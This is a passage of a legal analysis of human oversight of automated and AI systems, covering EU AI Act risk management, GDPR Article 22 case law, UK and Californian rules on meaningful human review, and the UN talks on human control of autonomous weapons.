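Article 14(2), as the European Commission reproduces it, directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite "other requirements set out in this Section", which include those of Article 9. On a natural reading, the X-ray company first reduces the risk and judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the radiologist then deals with that remaining risk. But the company may have judged it acceptable only because it assumed that she would catch most of the software's errors. It would then be counting her oversight twice,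 first as a reason to accept the risk and again as the safeguard against it.

The Act's text gives good reasons to let the provider count the radiologist's oversight when it assesses risk. Article 9(5) allows "mitigation and control measures" without excluding human ones. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider the combined effect of all the requirements in the section, which include oversight. The provider must also identify oversight measures before the sale, so it will know about them when it assesses the risk. The most practical reason is that the system is intended for use with a radiologist who reads every image, so the risk of its intended use can't be assessed without taking her into account.

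If the company counts the radiologist's review and she has a minute for each unmarked image, three urgent cases a year go unrecognised instead of 30. But a company could use the same method to justify much worse software. Suppose a competitor's product leaves 100 of 1,000 urgent images unmarked, and the competitor assumes radiologists will recognise 97 of them. By its own calculation, its remaining risk is also three unrecognised cases. If the radiologists have only ten seconds per image and recognise 60 per cent, as in the earlier example, the competitor's product leaves 40 urgent cases unrecognised and the first company's leaves 12.

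This wouldn't happen if the company couldn't count her work. The company would have to judge all 30 unmarked images acceptable based on the software's performance alone, and her work would then add an extra margin. But this restriction would also keep out products that are safe only as aids to a professional, even where the professional reliably does her part. It also fits badly with Article 9(4), because a provider can't consider the combined effect of the requirements if it has to leave one of them out.

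The most defensible answer is that the provider may count oversight only to the extent that it has evidence that oversight works under the conditions it should expect. Article 9 supports this through its rules on testing and its reference to the presumable context of use. If the X-ray company expects hospitals to give radiologists ten seconds, it should use the catch rate for ten-second reviews. Experiments on human reviewers show how far an assumed catch rate can differ from the real one.

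The company must also include foreseeable misuse in this calculation. If radiologists leave a fifth of the unmarked images unread, and the software's misses are spread evenly, six of the 30 urgent images go unread. At a minute per image, the radiologists fail to recognise a tenth of the other 24, or 2.4 on average. The expected total is 8.4 a year instead of three, mostly because of the misuse. The company can't offer the radiologist as the safeguard against this misuse, because her failure to read the images is the hazard. It needs a separate control, such as the worklist that keeps a case open.

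Article 14(2) still has a purpose under this interpretation. Overseers can notice faults that the provider never identified, for example if the hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images the software handles badly. The limit in Article 9(3) doesn't apply to Article 14, so oversight may also address risks that the provider could not reasonably reduce. Nobody can estimate how often overseers will catch faults that nobody has thought of, so a provider should not lower its estimate of the remaining risk because overseers might catch such faults. The text doesn't compel this interpretation, and no court has ruled on the point.

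### How far the provider must go

Article 9 says little about safety measures that are possible but expensive. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, addresses these cases with the safety-law principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On his reading, providers must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits.

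Suppose that an improvement to the X-ray software would cost €250,000 a year and prevent harm that the company values at €100,000. If the company weighed costs and benefits equally, it would reject the improvement. ALARP might well require it, because a cost two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate, especially when patients could die. "As far as technically feasible", taken literally, would require it at any price.

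A similar dispute arose over medical devices. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for these devices, treated the European requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" as analogous to ALARP. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the Commission objected in 2010, and that the standards body later clarified, in cooperation with the Commission, that the European rule did not allow economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that manufacturers no longer knew when they had reduced risk enough. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document, so the strict rule encouraged companies to hide how they made their decisions.

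The EU's medical device regulation now defines "as far as possible" as reducing risk without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. Guidance on ISO 14971 gives the example of an electrosurgical unit. The rule doesn't require cutting the unit's power below the level at which it works, even though that would make it safer in one sense. Similarly, the X-ray company could set its software to mark half of all images. The software would miss fewer urgent cases, but urgent patients would wait in a much longer queue of marked images. Article 9 of the AI Act has no equivalent clause on benefits. A sensible provider would still reject the change, and could cite paragraph 4, which requires an "appropriate balance".

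It is doubtful that the Act adopts ALARP. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while lawmakers were still negotiating, preferred a test of reasonableness and suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" between the Commission's "as far as possible" and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". Lawmakers chose the Parliament's phrase and kept several of its softer terms, such as "appropriate and targeted" measures. But they dropped the Parliament's wording that the provider must "reasonably" judge the risk acceptable, and its proposal to weigh measures against the system's benefits. Teichmann's reading therefore fits control measures fairly well, since paragraph 5 requires them "where appropriate". It fits design less well, because the text there mentions feasibility but not cost.

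Some article numbers cited in this literature differ from those in the enacted Act. Fraser and Bello y Villarino discuss acceptable risk under Article 9(4), which became Article 9(5). The draft Article 9 also referred to the "state of the art", which the enacted article doesn't mention, although Recital 65 does. Teichmann cites Article 9(5) correctly but places the duty to label deepfakes in Article 52, when it is in Article 50 of the enacted Act.

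### Risks to rights

ALARP comes from fields where people can roughly estimate a harm and the cost of preventing it. Grozdanovski and De Cooman object in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the risks in the AI Act proposal were threats of rights violations, which are difficult to quantify, rather than measurable threats of physical harm. This objection is too sweeping for the X-ray system, since a hospital can count delayed diagnoses, but it has force when the delays mainly affect one group.

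Suppose that half of the 1,000 urgent images are of women, and that the software leaves 25 of the women's images unmarked but only five of the men's, so the total is still 30. The company might calculate that collecting more images of women would cost far more than catching the additional cases is worth, and under ALARP it could then stop. But women would still face five times the risk that men do, and a calculation based on the total doesn't count that difference as a wrong in itself. If the difference amounts to unlawful discrimination, the cost of correcting it may be no defence.

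Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for bias or intrusion into privacy, and that weighing benefits against risks to rights takes political and ethical judgment. He expects developers, standards bodies and regulators to share that task, with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as a reference point. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, which makes it harder to claim that the law already includes one.

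Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that someone has to weigh costs against risks to rights, but they question who may do so. Companies have an interest in settling uncertainties cheaply, and they cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted so as not to fall behind OpenAI. Technology industry insiders typically dominate standards bodies, which have little experience of human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore call for regulators to guide these judgments and for affected groups to have a say. The Parliament wanted Article 9 itself to provide for involving experts and external stakeholders. That provision ended up in Recital 65, which helps to interpret the Act but does not bind providers, and which recommends involving them only "when relevant".

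### The missing standards

Much of this would be easier to apply with finished standards, but those on risk management and human oversight are still in development. EN 18228 will give providers an order in which to reduce risks, but the X-ray company can't work out from that order how many missed images are acceptable, or whether it may count the radiologist as a safeguard.

For medical devices, the rules may change again before they apply. Article 9 already lets a manufacturer combine its AI risk management with the process required by medical device law, so the X-ray company can build on its ISO 14971 file and add the risks to fundamental rights. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify which requirements of the AI Act it will limit where product law offers equal or better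 protection. The provisions it is allowed to limit include Articles 9 and 14.

### What the hospital does about the remaining risk

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services for most of the systems listed in Annex III, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed and in what ways, how they will carry out human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs. Since the 2026 amendments, they can reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

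The hospital may not have to carry out this assessment. Its X-ray system is high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 27 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a public hospital that used the software to sort patients in its emergency department might have to carry out an assessment. A hospital that used it only for routine X-rays probably wouldn't, although an assessment would be a good time to ask who reads the unmarked images at night.

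Once the system is in use, Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor it according to the instructions. If the hospital has reason to think that following the instructions could make the system present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. "Risk" here means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, a definition the Act takes from EU product law. The company disclosed that the system misses three images in every hundred, so that rate would not normally oblige the hospital to stop using it. If the head of radiology compared the system's marks with the finished reports and found that it missed ten in every hundred, the hospital probably would have to stop. The company's view of acceptable risk therefore influences when its customers have to act, though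 the authorities don't have to share that view.

The duty to suspend also assumes that the hospital is following the instructions. If its radiologists have stopped reading unmarked images, the hospital is already in breach, and it has to have them resume reading those images or stop relying on the marks.

Serious incidents include those in which a system causes death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The deployer must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 generally gives the provider 15 days to report after learning of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Medical device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries, so providers of medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental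 rights obligations under Article 73. If a patient died after the software left his collapsed lung unmarked, the company would report the death under medical device law. If the software kept missing the condition in women, the company might also have to report under the AI Act.

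## When a human reviewer counts under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so regulators and courts have already had to decide when a human's part in a decision is real. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers a bank whose software refuses loans by itself, but not one where a loan officer reads the software's score and then makes her own decision.

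Credit-scoring software stays high-risk under the AI Act even if an officer approves every decision, but under the GDPR the officer's involvement can take those decisions outside Article 22. This gives a bank a reason to put an employee's name on each refusal, whether or not the employee reviews it.

Where Article 22 applies, a solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, also need explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

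### Authority, competence and influence

Article 22 doesn't define "solely". In its guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party said that human oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The Working Party thus rejected a literal reading of a GDPR recital that gives the example of online recruitment "without any human intervention", which would let a company escape the article by having anyone click a button. The Working Party was a body of European data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Board has since replaced it.

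A bank can document a reviewer's authority and competence with a job description and a training certificate, but the reviewer's influence on decisions is harder to establish. If a loan officer has confirmed the last 500 refusals the software proposed, she may have read each file and agreed, or she may have confirmed them without checking. To find out, a regulator would have to look at how she worked, for example whether she ever asked an applicant for more documents. The guidelines sensibly set no minimum rate of disagreement, because a bank could meet one by having staff reverse a few refusals at random.

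The radiologist with ten seconds per image easily meets part of this test, because she can contradict the software and is competent to read an X-ray. But ten seconds is hardly enough to consider all the relevant data if that includes the referral note and the patient's earlier images.

### A score that decides

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a case in which a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

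The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA had that information but claimed not to be the decision-maker, and the lender, which made the decision, didn't have it. The German court that referred the case, now usually called SCHUFA, saw that this left the woman with no one who would have to give her the information.

The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons). TLT, another law firm, reports that the Court accepted the German court's account of lending practice, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also shared the concern about a gap in protection. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody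 invokes it. The case then went back to the German court to decide whether national law allowed this kind of scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated only the use of a score, not its calculation.

It is less clear whether a loan officer at the bank would have changed the result. According to a practitioner's commentary on Mondaq, the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person at the bank makes the decision with real reflection and not merely for show. This fits the ruling if the officer weighs the score against other information and sometimes lends despite a poor score, since the bank then no longer draws strongly on the score. If she nearly always follows the score, her presence doesn't clearly help SCHUFA.

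The phrase "in almost all cases" is weak evidence of deference, because a lender that follows a score 98 times in 100 may be deferring to it or may have checked it and agreed. The CJEU didn't have to decide between these explanations in SCHUFA, because nobody had shown that the lender made any independent assessment. A court dealing with a conscientious reviewer would have to decide, and there is no percentage threshold in SCHUFA for it to apply.

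### Reviewing passengers the software has flagged

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU considered a system that always includes a human check. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to a national unit, whose software compares them with databases and preset criteria. If the software finds a match, a staff member must review it individually before the unit passes the name to the police or another authority. The Court interpreted this directive in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the ruling is not about Article 22, but it covers what reviewers need in more detail.

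The Court noted that the automated step has a "fairly substantial margin of error". According to figures in the judgment, reviewers found that at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been flagged wrongly. The Court therefore made the system's lawfulness depend on the reviewers, saying that its appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules for weeding out false matches and discriminatory results, and the units must document the reviews.

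The Court also restricted the software to protect the review. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the ruling excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. If the technology is opaque, it might be impossible to work out why a program matched a particular passenger, who could then not challenge the match effectively in court. Opacity would presumably also prevent the reviewer from judging whether the match makes sense.

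This is the clearest judicial support for counting a human reviewer as a safeguard, a question that Article 9 of the AI Act leaves open. The Court accepted the reviewer only with conditions on how the review works. The review also corrects only false positives. If the software flags 600 travellers and 500 are innocent, careful staff can clear the 500, but they never see a dangerous passenger the software missed. A hospital that had radiologists check only the marked X-rays would have the same problem, since the three missed images in every hundred are all unmarked.

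### An explanation the person can use

People can contest an automated decision only if they can find out what was wrong with it. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the refusal followed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good.

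The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A Mondaq review of the year's judgments explains that if an agency claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the competing rights. SCHUFA could therefore no longer decide for itself to withhold its factors and weights.

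A loan officer would benefit from the same explanation. If she learns that the software would have approved the applicant had he lived at the same address for one more year, she can ask whether that year should matter.

### Attempts to change Article 22

Article 22 has survived a European Commission proposal to rewrite it. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus package for data law, which is separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it.

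The member states seem to have rejected this change. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it was apparently gone from a compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October, and the summary of that position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists several GDPR amendments but none to Article 22. The change could still return, because the European Parliament has not yet adopted its position and negotiations will start only once it does, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

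The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on Article 22 in 2026. According to a case note on Mondaq, its 19 March judgment in Brillen Rottler concerned people who abuse their right to request their data.

### The British test

The United Kingdom has now written the regulators' standard into its own version of the GDPR, which it kept after leaving the EU. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of cases.

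The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes them as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company can now generally take significant decisions by software alone if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most companies, the test for whether a human reviewer counts determines whether they owe those safeguards. The Act keeps a restriction on decisions involving sensitive data, so for those the test still determines whether the decision is lawful.

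The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never looked at it, although her involvement would be merely token under the general test.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained the general test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in which ADM stands for automated decision-making, a reviewer should:

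- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision relies.

The reviewer should review every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, since the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, which it should record. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains, so the decision remains solely automated.

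In another of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this review as meaningful but doesn't say what the manager checked. She added little if she only confirmed that the system had counted enough late arrivals, but she exercised the discretion the ICO asks for in its guidance if she asked whether the employee's train had been cancelled.

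The hospital would find it hard to meet the requirement to review a decision before it takes effect. When the X-ray software leaves an image unmarked, the patient drops down the queue before the radiologist has seen it. The ICO defines a decision broadly enough to include that ranking, and it lists access to medical treatment among the effects that can be significant. The delay hardly matters to a patient with healthy lungs but could kill one with a collapsed lung. When only some people face a significant effect, the ICO recommends safeguards for everybody unless the organisation can confidently identify those people. The hospital needs the software because it can't identify these patients in advance.

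On this view, sorting the worklist is a solely automated decision based on health data, even though a radiologist makes every diagnosis. The hospital would need explicit consent or a suitable legal basis in the public interest. It could argue that the queue order is only a step towards the diagnosis, but in SCHUFA the CJEU treated a preliminary score as a decision because of its influence on the outcome.

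The guidance could still change, because the ICO does not appear to have published a final version since the consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the regulator's views to feed into a statutory code of practice. Organisations seem to need one, as the ICO (2026) reported evidence in a draft impact assessment in May 2026 that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO had also spoken to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers reports that it concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably taking solely automated decisions, often without realising it.

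### California's definition

California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that set three conditions for human involvement in a decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse that output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. If she meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

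If the human reviewer doesn't meet the legal standard, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, such as hiring, generally has to notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and let them opt out. In many cases, instead of the opt-out, it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

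The Californian definition resembles the ICO's draft but, unlike the draft, is binding law. It covers less than SCHUFA, which applies to a score on which a lender draws strongly. An earlier version came close to that standard by covering technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, but the agency dropped this. An employer can therefore give a software ranking great weight as long as its recruiter analyses the other relevant information and is free to disagree. Neither the Californian rule nor the ICO's list specifies how much time a reviewer must have.

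### What the European Data Protection Supervisor's staff recommend

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the Supervisor's technology unit, examines why human oversight fails. It covers much that the legal tests leave out, but it does not interpret the law or represent the Supervisor's policy.

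The paper describes twelve mistaken assumptions about the technology, the people who oversee it, and how the two work together. One is that a system will hand difficult cases to a human. Many systems have no mechanism for doing so, even when they detect uncertainty in their outputs. Another is that operators with formal authority to override a system can use it. Advisers at Poland's public employment service could override a profiling algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. The paper also rejects the assumption that a person can make up for a defective system, because organisations that rely on it may test the system less thoroughly and leave operators to find subtle errors in too little time.

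The paper's argument closest to Article 22 is that a decision supervised by a human can still be automated in effect, if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the paper says, organisations should treat the system as if it ran by itself. This is a cautious rule for designing safeguards, but it would be difficult to apply as a legal test. Two officers could confirm the same refusal, and only the one who deferred to the machine would have taken an automated decision.

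TechDispatch calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. Both definitions depend on results, whereas the data protection tests depend mostly on what the reviewer is able to do and whether she does it. A careful review that confirms a correct decision can therefore pass the data protection tests, but it is hard to see what it improved, as TechDispatch's definition of "meaningful" requires.

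The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing risk that takes account of the people affected. Neither the ICO's list nor California's includes intentions. A loan officer whose bonus depends on refusing risky applicants has the authority and competence to correct an unfair refusal but little reason to do it. Since a regulator can't inspect her intentions, it can inspect the bonus scheme instead.

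The recommended measures cover several of the gaps. Organisations should give operators enough time, protect them from repercussions when they override the system, and train them on real examples of its failures. Where speed isn't critical, operators can record their own judgment before they see the system's output. Two people can review important decisions, either one after the other or in parallel without knowing each other's conclusions. The paper says parallel review better protects independent judgment, which would be a good reason to read "separately" in the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches as meaning parallel review.

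The paper suggests testing reviewers' attention when errors are rare. Airport scanners already show staff fictional threats at unpredictable moments and then tell them whether they caught each one. The hospital could insert old X-rays with known collapsed lungs among the unmarked images. This would keep radiologists alert and measure how many errors they catch. A provider needs that evidence before it counts their work as a safeguard.

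TechDispatch accepts that organisations that make very large numbers of decisions may review only a sample. But it warns that the review then comes after the harm, and that people outside the sample get no protection from it. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks for much the same reason, since nobody reviews the remaining decisions.

### What happens to the remaining risk

Data protection law leaves some of the remaining risk to the people affected by a decision, who can contest it. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 40 loan applicants in a year. If ten of them contest the refusal and the bank corrects eight, the other 32 still have no loan. Contesting works best for harms that people notice and can still reverse, whereas the patient whose unmarked X-ray is waiting in a queue doesn't know there is anything to contest.

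The right to contest a decision under Article 22 also depends on whether the reviewer counts as having taken it. If a loan officer genuinely considers every application but misses 25 of the 40 errors, those 25 applicants have no such right, because a human took the decision. They can still ask the bank to correct inaccurate data. Review before a decision and a challenge afterwards would catch different errors, but under Article 22 applicants cannot contest a decision that a human has genuinely reviewed beforehand.

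The impact assessment in Article 35 doesn't have this weakness. An organisation must carry one out before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article specifically covers systematic and extensive evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, and the evaluation need only be "based on" automated processing, not "solely" based on it. The bank therefore has to assess its scoring system even if an officer takes every decision. It must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures against them. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the bank should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

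The GDPR has no equivalent of the AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the data protection impact assessment is the natural place to consider such misuse. If the bank sets its officers a target of 100 files a day, it can predict that some will start confirming scores without reading the files. Those decisions are then solely automated, even though the software hasn't changed, so the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and must provide the required safeguards.

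If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain, the bank must consult the data protection authority under Article 36 before it starts. The article is clumsily worded. It refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which would literally include risks the bank has already dealt with. A recital clarifies that the duty covers risks the organisation can't mitigate by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, for instance because the bank hasn't reduced the risk enough, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six. It can also prohibit the processing.

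This involves a regulator, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act leaves the first judgment about remaining risk to the provider. But the bank still decides whether the remaining risk is high. If it wrongly assumes that its loan officers will catch most errors, it may rate the risk as moderate and never consult the regulator, which could then miss the cases where its advice would matter most.

### Passing one test and failing the other

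The test in data protection law is the human's part in each decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system. Suppose the loan officer reads every file in full, treats the score as one factor among several, and often disagrees with it. Article 22 of the GDPR then doesn't apply to her decisions. Suppose also that the software underrates self-employed people, and that its provider has neither disclosed this nor supplied any way to compare scores across groups. She sees two self-employed applicants a day, and each low score looks plausible on its own, so she is unlikely to notice the pattern.

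Once the AI Act's duties apply, this system could fail Article 14 despite her careful work, because nobody at the bank can properly understand its limitations or detect the pattern. It could also fail if she could reject any individual score but nobody could stop the software from producing them. Verification of a face match by one competent officer could satisfy the data protection test but not the AI Act, which usually requires two people to verify the match before anyone acts on it.

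Conversely, a bank might let its software refuse loans on its own while a well-trained team watches for anomalies, compares results across groups and can switch the system off at any time. This could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision. But under the GDPR every refusal would still be solely automated, and the bank would need a contract, a law or the applicant's explicit consent to justify it.

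## Human control in the negotiations on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. For more than a decade, states have debated whether to write one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

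The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't appear in *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Some states dislike even the draft's milder "human judgement and control". In September 2026, Israel's delegate said that these words, read as one concept, could suggest that a person must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. He added that judgement and control are only possible means of complying with existing legal rules, not a separate rule, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. The worry is understandable, because new wording may turn out years later to have created a duty that a state didn't expect when it accepted the text.

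The substance of meaningful human control is much harder to reject than the phrase. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander can do none of this without some idea of what the weapon will hit. Russia sees no need for new restrictions, but the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records it describing human control as an important element in ensuring compliance. It wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) observed that the measures under discussion reflect how armed forces already use weapons, including existing autonomous ones. States can therefore negotiate over a weapon's range or running time without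 conceding that a separate legal standard of human control exists.

### The American formula

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It does not appear to have published another revision in 2026.

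In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, including a decision that the use will be lawful, and doesn't mean manual control. Article 36 wanted a person to start each attack, but under the directive a commander could apparently approve a patrol of several hours and leave the individual attacks to the weapon.

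The directive is stricter about engineering. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. The department must test a weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials must approve the weapons the directive covers before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but Congress has since required the department to report any waiver.

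The December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate", but "control" suggests that a commander must be able to act on her judgement as well as form one. The draft also lists measures for exercising that judgement and control. However, the Geneva text is not binding, whereas the directive binds the people who build and field American weapons.

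### Five measures in the December draft

Suppose a commander launches a drone to search for enemy artillery along 20 kilometres of road. The drone identifies guns by itself and attacks them without asking for human approval. The GGE on LAWS draft treats it as an autonomous weapon even though a person has told it what to look for. The draft says that states "should" ensure human judgement and control over such a weapon through five measures, among others, whereas it words its bans as prohibitions.

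States should operate the drone under a responsible chain of command and control. A human has to assess the legal obligations, especially how they apply to the effects of letting the drone identify, select and attack targets, and take due account of ethics. Before the launch, someone in command, not necessarily the person who launches the drone, would have to ask what it does when it meets a lorry carrying pipes that look like gun barrels.

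The people responsible for using the drone should also be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. They can do this partly by limiting the types of targets it may attack alone, how long and over what area it may operate, and how many attacks it may make. The draft gives no figures for any of these limits. Suppose two of every 100 strikes hit the wrong object. Over 100 missions, there will be about six wrong strikes if each drone makes three strikes per mission, and about 20 if each makes ten. A limit on the number of attacks brings a human decision back sooner, though it doesn't make the drone more accurate. Norway defended this limit as a practical way to require fresh authorisation. A limit on duration instead guards against changing conditions, since a road that is empty at noon may be full of refugees by evening.

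Under the third measure, the drone should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. It could presumably fly around a storm but not add lorries to its list of targets. The word "significantly" leaves some cases unclear, such as extending the search area by two kilometres. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, which would have let the software widen its own task as long as the result was lawful.

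States should also ensure that somebody can deactivate the drone in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" means that a self-destruct timer might be enough, even if nobody can recall the drone. A timer set for two hours limits how long a mistake can continue, but it doesn't help a commander who learns after ten minutes that refugees are on the road. Article 14 of the AI Act is stricter on this point because it requires that overseers be able to intervene in a system or stop it.

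The last measure limits the drone to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) cites this paragraph as an earlier version of a rule that the ICRC wants restored. The rule would allow attacks only on military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars. A tank is much less likely to lose its military status between launch and strike than a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and lose that status when they get off.

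### Control before the attack

None of these measures requires a person to watch the drone choose each gun. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked delegations whether humans could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and attacks a target. By September 2026 many delegations accepted that humans could. Canada spoke of direct or indirect control before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. The ICRC said that humanitarian law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

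Singapore gave the most convincing example, air defence against missiles that arrive within seconds. An operator would have no time to judge each missile, so a rule requiring continuous intervention would either ban such a defence or reduce the operator to pressing a button without thinking. People have to exercise control earlier, by deciding where to place the system, what it may fire at and when to switch it on.

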